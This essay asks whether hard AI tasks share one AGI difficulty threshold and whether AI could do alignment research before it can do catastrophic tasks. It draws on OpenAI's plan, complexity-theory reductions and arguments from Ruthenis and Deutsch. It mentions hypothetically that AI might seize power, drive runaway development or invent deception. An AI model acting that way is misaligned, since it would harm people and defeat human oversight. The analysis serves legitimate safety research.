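# AGI-completeness: do hard AI tasks share one difficulty threshold, and can alignment research be easier than dangerous tasks?

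## What AGI-completeness means and where the claim comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. A narrow system, such as a chess program, performs well in only one or a few domains. A task is AGI-complete if AGI can do it and nothing short of AGI can. The older term is AI-complete. Both terms borrow from computer science, where "completeness" rests on formal reductions, which turn every instance of one problem into an instance of another. When people call tasks such as driving a car or writing a book AGI-complete, they are mostly using the term by analogy.

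The idea matters in AI safety because some developers hope to hand over to AI much of alignment research, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This plan looks safest if the AI doing the research is too weak to do serious harm. A dangerous task, in this context, is one that could lead to catastrophe if an AI did it, such as carrying out a large cyberattack, helping someone make a biological weapon, driving runaway AI development or seizing power. If alignment research and the dangerous tasks all require the same level of capability, any system that can do the research will also be able to do the dangerous tasks.

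### OpenAI's plan and Elverlin's objection

The plan appeared in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research*, which Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu published on 24 August 2022. OpenAI would train models on human feedback, train models to help people evaluate AI output, and eventually train models to do alignment research themselves. Leike, Schulman and Wu knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and they thought finding one was probably very difficult. They proposed the more modest goal of building and aligning a system that makes faster and better progress on alignment than people can, with human researchers moving from producing research to reviewing it. This relied on their belief that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it.

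Leike and his co-authors argued that such a system could be "narrower", since it would need human-level ability only in the relevant domains. They expected it to be easier to align than a general-purpose system or one much smarter than people. They thought language models were especially suitable because these models learn a great deal about human values from text, do not act as independent agents out of the box, and can do the work without unrestricted internet access, since much of it is writing or code. OpenAI's models at the time were not capable enough.

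The authors ended their list of limitations by conceding that aligning a model good enough to speed up alignment research might be no easier than aligning AGI. They wrote that the least capable models that could help "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned", in which case OpenAI would not get much help from its own systems.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, disagreed with OpenAI's plan but praised the company for publishing one. Rob Bensinger's *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* (2022) relayed their request that readers write down their own criticisms before the two published theirs. One reader replied with a list of the plan's assumptions, including that "AGI alignment" is not "AGI complete". The reader granted that OpenAI had acknowledged the problem, but found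 no explanation of how it would check this assumption, and asked whether it would keep raising capabilities, hoping each time that the new model was strong enough to help.

Søren Elverlin took up the same challenge on LessWrong, a forum for much of the debate about AI risk. In *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T* (18 January 2023), he judged the plan by a management checklist under which goals should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Under "achievable", he called it implausible that an AI could be general enough to contribute to alignment research but too narrow to be dangerous. His reasons were that people had called much easier problems AGI-complete and that research is widely thought to require general reasoning ability.

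A commenter asked Elverlin which easier problems he meant and why they were AGI-complete. He answered that he had not seen a rigorous treatment of the concept, and listed four problems that people had suggested: driving a car without human help, recognising objects by sight, building reliable machines that copy themselves, and having robots work with people.

He did not argue for any of the four, though he offered to bet that AI would not be able to write a book as valuable as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* long before it could drive across the United States. His first reason is therefore an appeal to reputation, and people calling a problem AGI-complete is weak evidence that it is. The point about general reasoning could be right even if narrow systems solved all four problems, and Leike has since argued at length about what alignment research requires.

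People continued to discuss the plan after the exchange. In April 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, in which he wrote that there is a real chance we can, but that there are many ways to fail. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that such a system could also do safety or alignment research.

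### The threshold claim and the ordering claim

Elverlin's objection mixes two claims that are easier to assess apart. Suppose for now that capability is a single number. Let c(T) be the least capability at which AI can do task T, and let g be the level of AGI. Then:

- T is AGI-complete if c(T) = g.
- T is AGI-hard if c(T) ≥ g, so that it needs at least AGI and perhaps more.

People often treat the two terms as synonyms, and some use them more loosely. For example, *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* describes language models as "not AGI-complete", meaning only that these systems fall short of AGI, which implies nothing about how difficult any task is.

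The threshold claim is that a large family of hard tasks becomes possible at about the same level of capability, so that c(T) is close to g for all of them. Elverlin had this in mind when he explained AGI-completeness as the idea that "a large class of tasks have the same difficulty". The ordering claim concerns alignment research in particular. Writing A for alignment research, it is the claim that

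c(A) < c(D) for every dangerous task D.

The claim that alignment research is easier than every dangerous task is demanding, because a single counterexample would refute it. Elverlin described it as something OpenAI hoped was true, and doubted it.

His doubt does not need the threshold claim. Two premises are enough. One is that alignment research is AGI-hard, so c(A) ≥ g. The other is that some dangerous task, call it D\*, needs no more than AGI, so c(D\*) ≤ g. Putting them together gives

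c(D\*) ≤ g ≤ c(A),

and the ordering claim is false. Hard tasks may differ from one another as much as they like. Alignment research could lie far above g, and the dangerous tasks could lie anywhere, provided that one of them is no higher than g. Elverlin's own wording fits this version better than the threshold version. If problems much easier than alignment research already need AGI, then alignment research needs at least AGI and quite possibly more, which makes it AGI-hard and perhaps not AGI-complete.

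The premise about dangerous tasks is hard to deny. People have made biological weapons and broken into important computer systems, and a system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks should be able to do the thinking behind at least one of these acts. So nearly all the dispute is about whether alignment research is AGI-hard.

Some invented numbers show how far apart the two claims are. Put AGI at 100.

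| Case | Detecting objects | Driving | Alignment research | Easiest dangerous task | Threshold claim | Ordering claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks level | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | true | false |
| Scattered, research late | 20 | 60 | 120 | 80 | false | false |
| Scattered, research early | 20 | 60 | 70 | 80 | false | true |
| Most tasks level, research early | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 | true | true |

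If narrow systems turn out to detect objects and drive cars well, we can rule out the cases in which those tasks need AGI, and with them the threshold claim as Elverlin illustrated it. Both scattered cases would remain possible, and the ordering claim is false in one and true in the other. Refuting the threshold claim would therefore remove one reason to doubt OpenAI's plan, but it would not show that AI can do alignment research before it can do dangerous tasks. Showing that would require comparing alignment research directly with the easiest dangerous task. As the last row shows, alignment research could also be an exception to the threshold claim, which covers a large family of tasks but not necessarily every task.

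The size of the difficulty gap between alignment research and dangerous tasks also matters. If alignment research needs a capability of 70, the easiest dangerous task needs 80, and capability rises by 20 points a year, developers have six months in which AI can do the research but none of the dangerous tasks. If the easiest dangerous task needs 71, they have less than three weeks. So if hard tasks share even roughly the same threshold, the plan could be useless in practice, even though alignment research is easier than the dangerous tasks.

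However, the plan does not depend on the ordering claim. In 2022 OpenAI claimed that narrower systems would be easier to align, and it said it was worried about models that were dangerous "if not properly aligned". A developer could use a system capable of great harm if it were aligned or contained well enough not to cause that harm. The ordering claim, if true, means that a mistake in aligning the research system would not be catastrophic, because the system would be unable to cause a catastrophe. Without it, developers must solve some of the alignment problem before they can safely ask AI for help with the rest.

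### Where the argument can break

The discussion so far treats capability as one number, but it may not be one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence. He wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI only has to surpass enough human abilities, not match all of them, to become very useful or very dangerous. Suppose that systems have separate scores for research and hacking, and that alignment research needs a research score of 80 while a catastrophic cyberattack needs a hacking score of 70. A system that scores 85 in research and 40 in hacking can do the alignment research but not the attack, while one that scores 50 and 75 can do only the attack. Neither task becomes possible first in general, so the useful question is whether developers can and will build the first kind of system, which is close to what OpenAI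 meant by "narrower".

But separate scores do not necessarily favour the plan. If abilities rise together in practice because the same training improves all of them, nobody will have the system with scores of 85 and 40, even though it is possible in theory. Pachocki's remark applies to danger as much as to usefulness. A system might be far worse than people at many things, and so fall well short of AGI, but still be good enough at a few things to cause a catastrophe.

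The argument also treats alignment research as a single task, with a single c(A). Alignment researchers write code, run experiments, read results, decide what to try next and judge whether an idea addresses the real problem, and there is no obvious reason these need the same capability. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that current models, given a description and some supervision, can already write the code, run the experiment and plot the results. It places such work on the lowest of four levels of automation that researchers have proposed. OpenAI divides AI research as a whole into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Between January and August 2026, its researchers' use of AI agents grew in all six, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents produced. By September, OpenAI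 considered that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

These figures describe AI research in general, and alignment research may divide differently. Still, they make it unlikely that one number describes the whole activity. The ordering claim could therefore be true for writing experiment code but false for choosing a research direction. How much partial automation speeds up research depends on what is left for people to do. If AI instantly does the parts that take half of researchers' time, the work as a whole goes at most twice as fast; if it does four fifths, at most five times as fast. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take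 up a growing share of its researchers' effort and to become the bottleneck. If those tasks also need general reasoning, Elverlin's objection still applies to the part of alignment research that matters most.

Finally, some dangerous tasks may need far less than AGI. This would undermine Elverlin's argument without helping OpenAI's plan. Suppose alignment research needs a capability level of 70 and a catastrophic cyberattack needs 50, with AGI still at 100. Elverlin would be wrong that alignment research is AGI-hard, but the ordering claim would still be false, and AGI-completeness would be irrelevant. This possibility is plausible. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model may have "critical" cyber capabilities, a grade in the company's own framework for dangerous abilities, and it restricted work on the model to more secure research environments. That was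 nineteen months before its target date for an automated AI researcher, though within weeks of the date by which it counted the intern as achieved.

Runaway AI development is a difficult case for the ordering claim, whatever the numbers are, because both it and alignment research consist largely of designing, running and interpreting experiments on AI systems. The reader who replied to Bensinger's post in 2022 thought assistants built for alignment research would probably be of some use for making AI more capable, and OpenAI now describes one automated researcher that would do both.

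## Completeness in computer science and whether it carries over to AI tasks

Several researchers have attempted the rigorous treatment of AGI-completeness that Elverlin had not seen. They modeled it on completeness in computer science, where the term has an exact meaning and proving one problem complete links its difficulty to that of thousands of others. If driving and philosophy were complete in the same sense, the claim that they share a difficulty threshold would have a mathematical basis instead of relying on their reputation for being hard.

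### Turing-completeness

In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of rules. He proved that a single such machine can imitate any other if its tape starts with a description of that machine. A system is Turing-complete if it can imitate every Turing machine. Nearly every programming language is Turing-complete, and so is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on.

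Turing-completeness is a threshold. All systems that reach it can compute exactly the same things, and extra features don't let them compute anything more. A system below it can compute only some of those things. Some arguments that general intelligence arrives all at once start from this pattern.

But the pattern holds only if time and memory are unlimited. A laptop and a data centre are equal by this standard, although only the data centre can train a large language model. Turing-completeness is also a property of machines, whereas the threshold claim is about tasks. A later branch of computer science defines a kind of completeness that applies to tasks and takes account of how much effort they need.

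### NP-completeness

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) pointed out in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that almost all the problems people want to solve are computable in Turing's sense. The practical question is whether a computer can solve them in a reasonable time. Complexity theory studies this question by measuring how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. Trying every possible string of n bits takes 2ⁿ steps, which is hopeless by n = 1,000. Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

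P is the class of problems that an efficient algorithm can solve. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an efficient algorithm can check, even if the solutions are very hard to find. Sudoku is the standard example, because a completed grid is quick to check. Every problem in P is also in NP. If P = NP, then all problems whose solutions are easy to check are also easy to solve. Aaronson compared this to everyone who can appreciate a great symphony being able to compose one.

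A problem L is NP-complete if it meets two conditions:

- **Membership:** L is in NP.
- **Hardness:** every problem in NP reduces to L in polynomial time.

A problem that meets the hardness condition, whether or not it meets the membership condition, is NP-hard.

A small example shows how a reduction works. In the satisfiability problem, SAT, we have a logical formula and want to know whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes the whole formula true. Take this formula:

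(a or b or c) and (not-a or b) and (not-b or not-c)

In another problem, a host has a list of possible guests, knows which pairs quarrel, and wants to know whether she can invite k guests, no two of whom quarrel. We can turn the formula into an instance of this problem as follows.

1. Create one guest for each entry in the formula. There are seven: a, b and c from the first bracket, not-a and b from the second, and not-b and not-c from the third.
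2. Make two guests quarrel if they come from the same bracket. This gives five quarrelling pairs.
3. Make two guests quarrel if they contradict each other, as a and not-a do. This gives four more pairs.
4. Set k to the number of brackets, which is three.

The host can invite b from the first bracket, b from the second and not-c from the third. This guest list corresponds to setting b to true and c to false, which makes the formula true whether a is true or false.

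This works for every formula. If some choice of values makes the formula true, then each bracket contains at least one true entry, and picking one from each bracket gives k guests who do not quarrel. Conversely, k guests who do not quarrel must come from k different brackets and cannot contradict one another, so we can make them all true together, which makes the formula true. The translation is fast, since a formula with m entries has fewer than m² pairs to check, and it never requires knowing whether the formula can be made true.

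This reduction turns SAT into the party problem, so anyone with a fast way to solve the party problem would also have a fast way to solve SAT. The party problem is therefore at least as hard as SAT. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that every problem in NP reduces to SAT, so every problem in NP also reduces to the party problem. Since a host can quickly check a proposed guest list, the party problem is itself in NP and is therefore NP-complete.

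In 1972 Richard Karp linked 21 problems in this way, and others have since added thousands. Aaronson lists physics, biology, industrial optimisation and logic among the fields they come from. None has an efficient solution unless P = NP, in which case they all do. Most complexity theorists assume that P and NP are different, but the links between the problems hold either way.

NP-completeness is informative because of these links. Formulas and parties have nothing obvious in common, and we would have little reason to think that a solution to one would solve the other just because people find both difficult. The reduction proves that it would and gives a method for doing it.

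### How "AI-complete" came into use

Fanya Montalvo, an AI researcher, coined "AI-complete" in the 1980s. John Mallery credited her in a footnote in *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (1988) and applied the term to understanding natural language. He explained that, by analogy with NP-completeness, an AI-complete problem is as hard as "making computers as intelligent as people". Erik Mueller had already used the term in his 1987 dissertation, *Daydreaming and Computation*, where he called daydreaming another AI-complete problem and said that solving any one AI problem would let us solve all the others.

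By 1991 the term was in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang. Its entry, *AI-complete*, applies the term to problems whose solution "presupposes" a solution to the problem of building human-level intelligence and which are "in other words, just too hard". Its examples are seeing and understanding language as well as a human does. According to the entry, these problems might look self-contained, but all attempts to solve them had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence the problems seemed to need. The 2003 edition kept almost the same wording and updated the year.

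These three accounts differ. In the Jargon File's version, nobody will build human-level vision before human-level intelligence, which makes vision AGI-hard in the terms used above. That could be true even if a vision system were useless for anything else. Mueller's claim is closer to NP-completeness, since a solution to one problem is supposed to provide solutions to the rest, but he relied on the analogy and gave no reductions. Mallery treated the two difficulties as equal but did not expect them to be overcome in one step. He predicted a series of language programs, each needing people to rewrite less of the text by hand first.

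In 2007 a few mathematicians and computer scientists discussed AI-completeness on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called it a worthwhile notion in *AI-completeness* (2007), even though nobody had proved anything to be AI-complete. His candidate was deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid, meaning true under every interpretation. Anyone who could do that, and could also find examples whenever a sentence asserted that something exists, could solve any problem that first-order logic can express.

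But no Turing machine can decide validity for every sentence. Joe Shipman (2007), replying under the same title, said the problem therefore looked AI-hard, and would be AI-complete only if people can compute things that Turing machines cannot. If people cannot, McCarthy's candidate meets the hardness condition but fails the membership condition, because AGI could not solve it either.

### Two attempts at a formal theory

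In 2003, while designing online tests to tell people from programs, Luis von Ahn and colleagues gave an early formal definition of a hard AI problem. They classed a problem as hard if no current program could solve it and the AI community agreed that it would be hard to find one that could. This matches how people use the word, but a problem can suddenly stop being hard, and two hard problems may be unrelated.

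*Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) extends the Turing machine so that it can query a person. In the simplest version of this human-assisted Turing machine, the person answers certain kinds of question instantly and correctly. Other versions account for the time the person takes, the chance that the answer is right, or the payment needed to get a good one. The difficulty of a problem is then measured by both the work done by the person and the work done by the computer.

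Suppose a program has to order n photographs from saddest to most cheerful. It could show a person two photographs at a time, which takes roughly n log n judgements, or ask for a score for each photograph, which takes n judgements but gives a rougher order. A better vision program might need to ask about only a few doubtful photographs. Measuring the person's time and the computer's time separately records this progress, whereas the task would count as "AI-complete" until the program needed no human judgements at all. The University of Illinois, where Amir worked, described his aim as a theory that relates fundamental AI problems to one another. Shahaf and Amir did propose reductions, such as turning written language into speech so that a system that understands speech can handle it. But the two measures do not imply that many problems share a threshold. In general they do not even rank problems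 by difficulty, since one problem may need more of the person's time and another more of the computer's.

Roman Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), stayed closer to NP-completeness. He imagined a "human oracle", a function that takes a string of text and returns an answer, and that has every cognitive ability any human has. An AI problem is one that the human oracle can solve. A problem C is then AI-complete if:

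- C is an AI problem, and
- some polynomial-time algorithm can convert any AI problem into C.

A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it.

Yampolskiy argued that the Turing test is AI-complete. In the test, a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden partner, and a machine passes if its answers are like a human's. The human oracle can pass because it performs at human level by definition. Any AI problem can also become part of a Turing test, because the judge can ask it as a question whose expected answer is the solution. Yampolskiy then reduced the Turing test to question answering, provided that questions can refer to earlier ones, and reduced question answering to understanding speech by running the questions through text-to-speech software. He classed programming as AI-hard, since one could ask for a program that replies to the judge as an average person would,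 but not as AI-complete, since some programming assignments might be beyond any human.

He also gave a rule of thumb for recognising AI-complete problems. Every question a judge might ask should fit into an instance of the problem, and the solution should supply the answer. Chess fails this test because a starting position on a standard board can hold only a little information.

### Reductions that do all the work

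Yampolskiy's definition has a flaw that complexity theorists encountered long ago in a different setting. Aaronson introduces it through an argument, made by some philosophers, that a waterfall could count as computing anything, including good chess moves, if its states were suitably labelled. He responds that using the waterfall to play chess would require an efficient procedure for turning a chess position into a starting state of the waterfall, and the final state back into a good move. He conjectures that any such procedure would amount to a chess program that could play just as well without the waterfall.

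The same thing happens if we define completeness for P by copying the definition for NP. Every problem in P would be complete, because the reduction has enough time to solve the first problem and can ignore the second. Complexity theorists avoid this by allowing only weaker reductions, such as ones that use very little memory. Aaronson argues more generally that two computations are equivalent in an interesting sense only if a process too weak to perform either one can translate between them.

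Suppose that AGI is possible on an ordinary computer and that it can answer, in polynomial time, any question a person can answer. Then we can convert any yes-or-no question in philosophy into noughts and crosses. We run the AGI on the question. If the answer is yes, we draw a position in which the player to move can win, and if it is no, we draw one in which she cannot. This conversion takes polynomial time, so noughts and crosses meets Yampolskiy's definition of an AI-complete problem. It does so even though nobody has written such an AGI yet, because the definition requires only that a suitable algorithm exists. By the same argument, anyone who thinks AGI can run efficiently on an ordinary computer has to accept that chess and almost everything else people can do are AI-complete under Yampolskiy's definition.

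We can repair the definition as Aaronson does, by requiring a translator without general intelligence. Yampolskiy's own examples still meet the definition, because copying out a question or reading it aloud takes no intelligence. But they meet it for an uninteresting reason, which is that the judge in a Turing test can ask any other question, so the test is as hard as all of them.

Complexity theory also has problems like this. One is to decide whether there is an answer that a given checking program will accept within a given time limit. Every problem in NP is a case of this one, almost by definition. Cook and Levin showed that SAT, which is not about programs, is just as hard. The theory of AI-completeness has no equivalent result. Such a result would require a simple way to translate general questions into cases of a task that looks narrow, such as driving.

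### From philosophy to driving

Such a translation would turn a question like "Is it wrong to break a promise that nobody remembers?" into a traffic situation. A perfect driver would drive through it, and a simple program would work out the answer from the car's path.

A billboard could display the question, followed by "turn left for yes and right for no". This passes Yampolskiy's test of capacity, since a road has room for as much text as we like. But good drivers don't have to obey billboards. A car that ignored the question and followed its route would be driving perfectly well, and we would learn nothing about promises from its path. If we insist that good drivers must answer any question beside the road, driving becomes as hard as philosophy, but only because we have defined driving to include answering philosophical questions.

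If we instead design the road so that ordinary good driving gives the answer, for instance by blocking the right-hand turn when the answer is yes, then whoever designs the road has to answer the question first. The car doesn't help to answer it, just as the waterfall in Aaronson's example doesn't help with the computation.

Nobody has proved that a cleverer translation is impossible, but the burden of proof is on those who call driving AGI-complete in the strict sense. The reverse translation looks no easier. An AI that could settle any question in philosophy might help engineers build a self-driving car, but it would not itself steer the car.

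People who call a problem AI-complete may mean that solving it would help to build solutions to other problems. Timothy Chow (2007), in *AI-completeness*, offered a definition along these lines on the same mailing list. He called a problem AI-complete if the methods used to build something that solves it can also be used to build something that solves any other problem requiring intelligence. The first solver need not be any use on the second problem. Chow thought it defensible that writing great novels is AI-complete, and obvious that noughts and crosses is not, because the methods that solve it give no clue about how to produce original mathematics. Go programs were still "hopelessly bad", but he conjectured that no two-player strategy game that people can follow is AI-complete.

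Chow noticed another weakness in the analogy. Complexity theory puts generalised versions of chess and go in harder classes than theorem-proving with a limit on proof length, but he expected computers to master games without the ideas needed for first-rate mathematics. A problem's complexity class is therefore a poor guide to how much intelligence it takes to solve.

His definition suits machine learning better than Yampolskiy's, because the same training methods can produce systems for very different tasks. However, it gives little support to the threshold claim. A method that carries over to a second task may need ten times as much data or computing power, and the solution may come years later. The formal notion has the same weakness. Any two NP-complete problems can be converted into each other in polynomial time, but "polynomial" includes n² and, in principle, n¹⁰⁰. Even a proof that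 driving and alignment research were equivalent up to polynomial factors could leave a very large gap between them in practice, and the size of that gap matters for OpenAI's plan.

### Worst case and typical case

A problem's difficulty also depends on which instances a system has to solve. NP-completeness concerns algorithms that work on every instance, including the worst. If P and NP differ, no efficient algorithm solves every SAT formula. But engineers routinely use SAT solvers to check chip designs and software, often with formulas that have hundreds of thousands of variables, because these formulas have structure that the solvers can exploit. The same solvers can fail on much smaller formulas. A well-known example encodes the obviously false claim that pigeons can each have their own hole when there is one fewer hole than pigeons. Standard solvers can fail to refute it with only a few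 dozen pigeons.

Driving may be similar. Nearly all driving consists of keeping to a lane, giving way and avoiding other people. Occasionally a driver meets a police officer shouting complicated directions, or a flooded road with a handwritten sign. A car might need general intelligence to handle every such case as well as a sensible person would, but much less to handle ordinary roads and stop or call for help otherwise. A car that calls a remote operator is, in effect, one of Shahaf and Amir's human-assisted machines, with the human doing a very small share of the work.

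The notation used earlier hid this distinction. Let c(T, r) be the least capability at which AI can handle a fraction r of the situations that task T involves. Then it is possible that

c(driving, 0.9999) < g ≤ c(driving, 1),

in which case people who call driving AGI-complete and people who expect narrow systems to drive most of us around could both be right. (Human drivers do not handle every situation either, so r = 1 is a stricter standard than the one we apply to ourselves.) A claim that some task is AGI-complete is therefore incomplete until someone says how reliably the AI must do it.

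Different values of r matter for different tasks. A criminal can try to break into thousands of computer systems and needs to get into only the weakest, so a low r may be enough for a dangerous task. In alignment research, a system that produces one good idea in a hundred could still be useful if people can recognise the bad ones, but the ninety-nine bad ideas are a serious problem if they cannot. If progress depends on a few unusually difficult questions, doing well on typical ones will not be enough.

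### An attempted proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Confusion between the worst case and the case of interest also affects a more ambitious argument. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest, Federico Adolfi and colleagues tried to prove that nobody can feasibly create human-level AI by training it on data about human behaviour. If they were right, no realistic amount of computing power would let this method produce AI that can do tasks requiring AGI.

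They imagined an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of pairs, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of behaviours appropriate in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as situations get larger, but no faster than the inverse of some polynomial. Her method must also succeed with reasonable probability. Van Rooij and colleagues called this problem AI-by-Learning, and their "Ingenia theorem" is that it is intractable.

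The proof is a reduction from Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem computer scientists already knew to be intractable. In that problem, we receive examples of inputs and outputs, with a promise that either some short program predicts the output perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. We have to say which. If Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method, we could give it the examples and check whether it returned a program that beats guessing. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, so she cannot have such a method.

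Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identified the flaw in this argument. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the artificial examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the reduction does not work. The proof does establish that no efficient method learns every such distribution, but it has been well known since the 1980s that some functions, such as those built from cryptography, are easy to compute and infeasible to learn from examples. Van Rooij and colleagues did not show that human behaviour resembles these functions.

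Guerzhoy pointed out that the proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so the same argument would imply that a computer cannot learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, or even to tell dark images from bright ones. Neural networks learned to sort ImageNet more than a decade ago. He compared the mistake to calling a particular SAT formula intractable because SAT is NP-complete. Formulas with only two entries in every bracket, for example, can be solved efficiently.

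He also doubted that the proof would be easy to repair. A new version would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for the built-in assumptions that help some learning systems with certain kinds of data, such as convolutional neural networks with images. It may not help to argue that at least part of human behaviour is unlearnable because people sometimes carry out arbitrary algorithms. People have little working memory and do long calculations on paper, and a learner that also sees the paper may have a much easier job.

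Guerzhoy's objection succeeds, though he did not claim to have shown that human-like behaviour can be learned efficiently. Even a repaired proof would not help with the ordering claim, because showing that AI cannot efficiently learn all of human behaviour would leave open which parts it can learn, and whether alignment research comes before or after dangerous tasks.

### Measuring intelligence on a single scale

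Another approach is to drop reductions and measure intelligence directly. If there were one correct scale, perhaps AGI would be a point on it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed such a scale in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ that gives out rewards totalling at most 1. V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

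The formula ranks all possible agents, from those that do badly everywhere to those that do well almost everywhere, but it sets no point at which an agent becomes general. An agent's score also doesn't determine which tasks it can do. For example, one agent might collect the full reward in a single environment with weight 1/16 and nothing elsewhere, while another collects the full reward only in two other environments with weight 1/32 each. Both score 1/16, but neither can do anything the other can. The threshold c(T) would have to be the lowest score at which agents become able to do task T, and this scale has no such score.

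The weights make the scale even less useful for comparing practical tasks. An accurate simulation of city traffic would take a very long program to describe. Even if it took only 1,000 bits, which is surely far too few, learning to drive in it would raise an agent's score by at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too little to detect. No algorithm can compute K exactly, either. Legg and Hutter meant their formula to define intelligence in general, not to predict which jobs AI will learn first. Anyone who expects many tasks to become possible together needs a reason based on how intelligent systems work or how people build them.

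## Arguments that general intelligence arrives at a threshold

The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis offered such a reason in 2023. He argued that general intelligence is a single algorithm that a mind either has or lacks, and that no system without it can contribute anything new to research. If he is right, any AI that can do original alignment research is an AGI, and Elverlin was right to doubt OpenAI's plan.

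### Generality as a switch

Ruthenis starts from two precedents. Turing-completeness is something a machine has or doesn't have. Probability theory is an example of mathematics allowing only one correct way to do something, since anyone who accepts a few simple conditions on reasoning from incomplete information ends up with its rules. General intelligence might likewise be all-or-nothing, and the same in every mind that has it. His argument that it really is so has four steps:

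1. People can model anything. We can imagine any mathematical object and can group objects into new ones that follow their own rules, as when a mass of traders becomes a market. Some systems are too complicated to hold in our heads, but we can use pen and paper, so Ruthenis regards our limits as merely quantitative.
2. An agent in the real world needs this ability. The world is too big to fit in its mind, so it has to rely on simplified models, and it can't know in advance what the next one will look like. Chemistry and geopolitics follow very different rules.
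3. Modelling is not enough. The agent also needs an algorithm that can take any model it has built and use it to make plans. Ruthenis identifies general intelligence with this planning algorithm.
4. The planner has to work on anything a Turing-complete modeller can produce, so it is all-or-nothing in the same way as Turing-completeness.

He illustrates the third step by contrasting people with animals. An animal learns about a new fruit by eating it, but a person who hears the rules of a new game can work out how to play well before the first move.

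Computers have been Turing-complete for decades, and programmers have combined them with many planning algorithms without getting general intelligence. Ruthenis answers that those programs lack the right planner. The deeper problem with the fourth step is that a planner can accept every model and still be almost useless. A program that tries every possible plan will accept any model we give it, but on most interesting problems it would never finish. Accepting every model may be all-or-nothing, but finding a good plan in a reasonable time is a matter of degree, and it may be much easier in chemistry than in geopolitics. The threshold claim is about what systems can do in practice, so it needs an argument that good planning is all-or-nothing too.

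Ruthenis partly concedes this. He expects the algorithm to appear slightly before a system can make full use of it, just as people had modern brains for thousands of years before they had civilisation. Such a "weak" AGI might give its planner little computing power and mostly follow habits. He thinks developers would probably miss this stage or train past it within a few steps.

He concludes that an AI assistant for alignment research would be either useless for new results or a threat to humanity, with "nothing in-between". He argues that inventing a new field of mathematics means mastering unfamiliar abstractions, and that a system able to do that also has the machinery to invent deception. His premises don't support so strong a conclusion, because he also says that engineering takes a body of knowledge about the physical world as well as the general algorithm. A system could therefore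 have the algorithm but lack the knowledge or resources that a particular dangerous task requires.

David Deutsch, a physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, also believes in a threshold but has a different theory of what lies beyond it. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he describes "jumps to universality". For example, an alphabet devised to write down the existing words of a language can also spell words that nobody has coined yet. He thinks human minds made a jump of this kind and became able to explain anything that can be explained. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he says that thinking means creating explanations by guessing and then criticising the guesses, and that every thinker must do it in fundamentally the same way.

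Deutsch therefore argues that giving an AI more predetermined functions will never make it general. He says chess engines, for example, have improved since 1948 only by narrowing their search ever further to moves likely to win. An AGI could instead choose the most interesting move or invent another game. Ruthenis thinks a general planner can serve any goal it is given, whereas Deutsch thinks an AGI must be able to choose and revise its own goals. Ruthenis also expects AGI to far surpass people, but Deutsch holds that human brains can think anything an AGI can, apart from differences in speed and memory that technology can remove.

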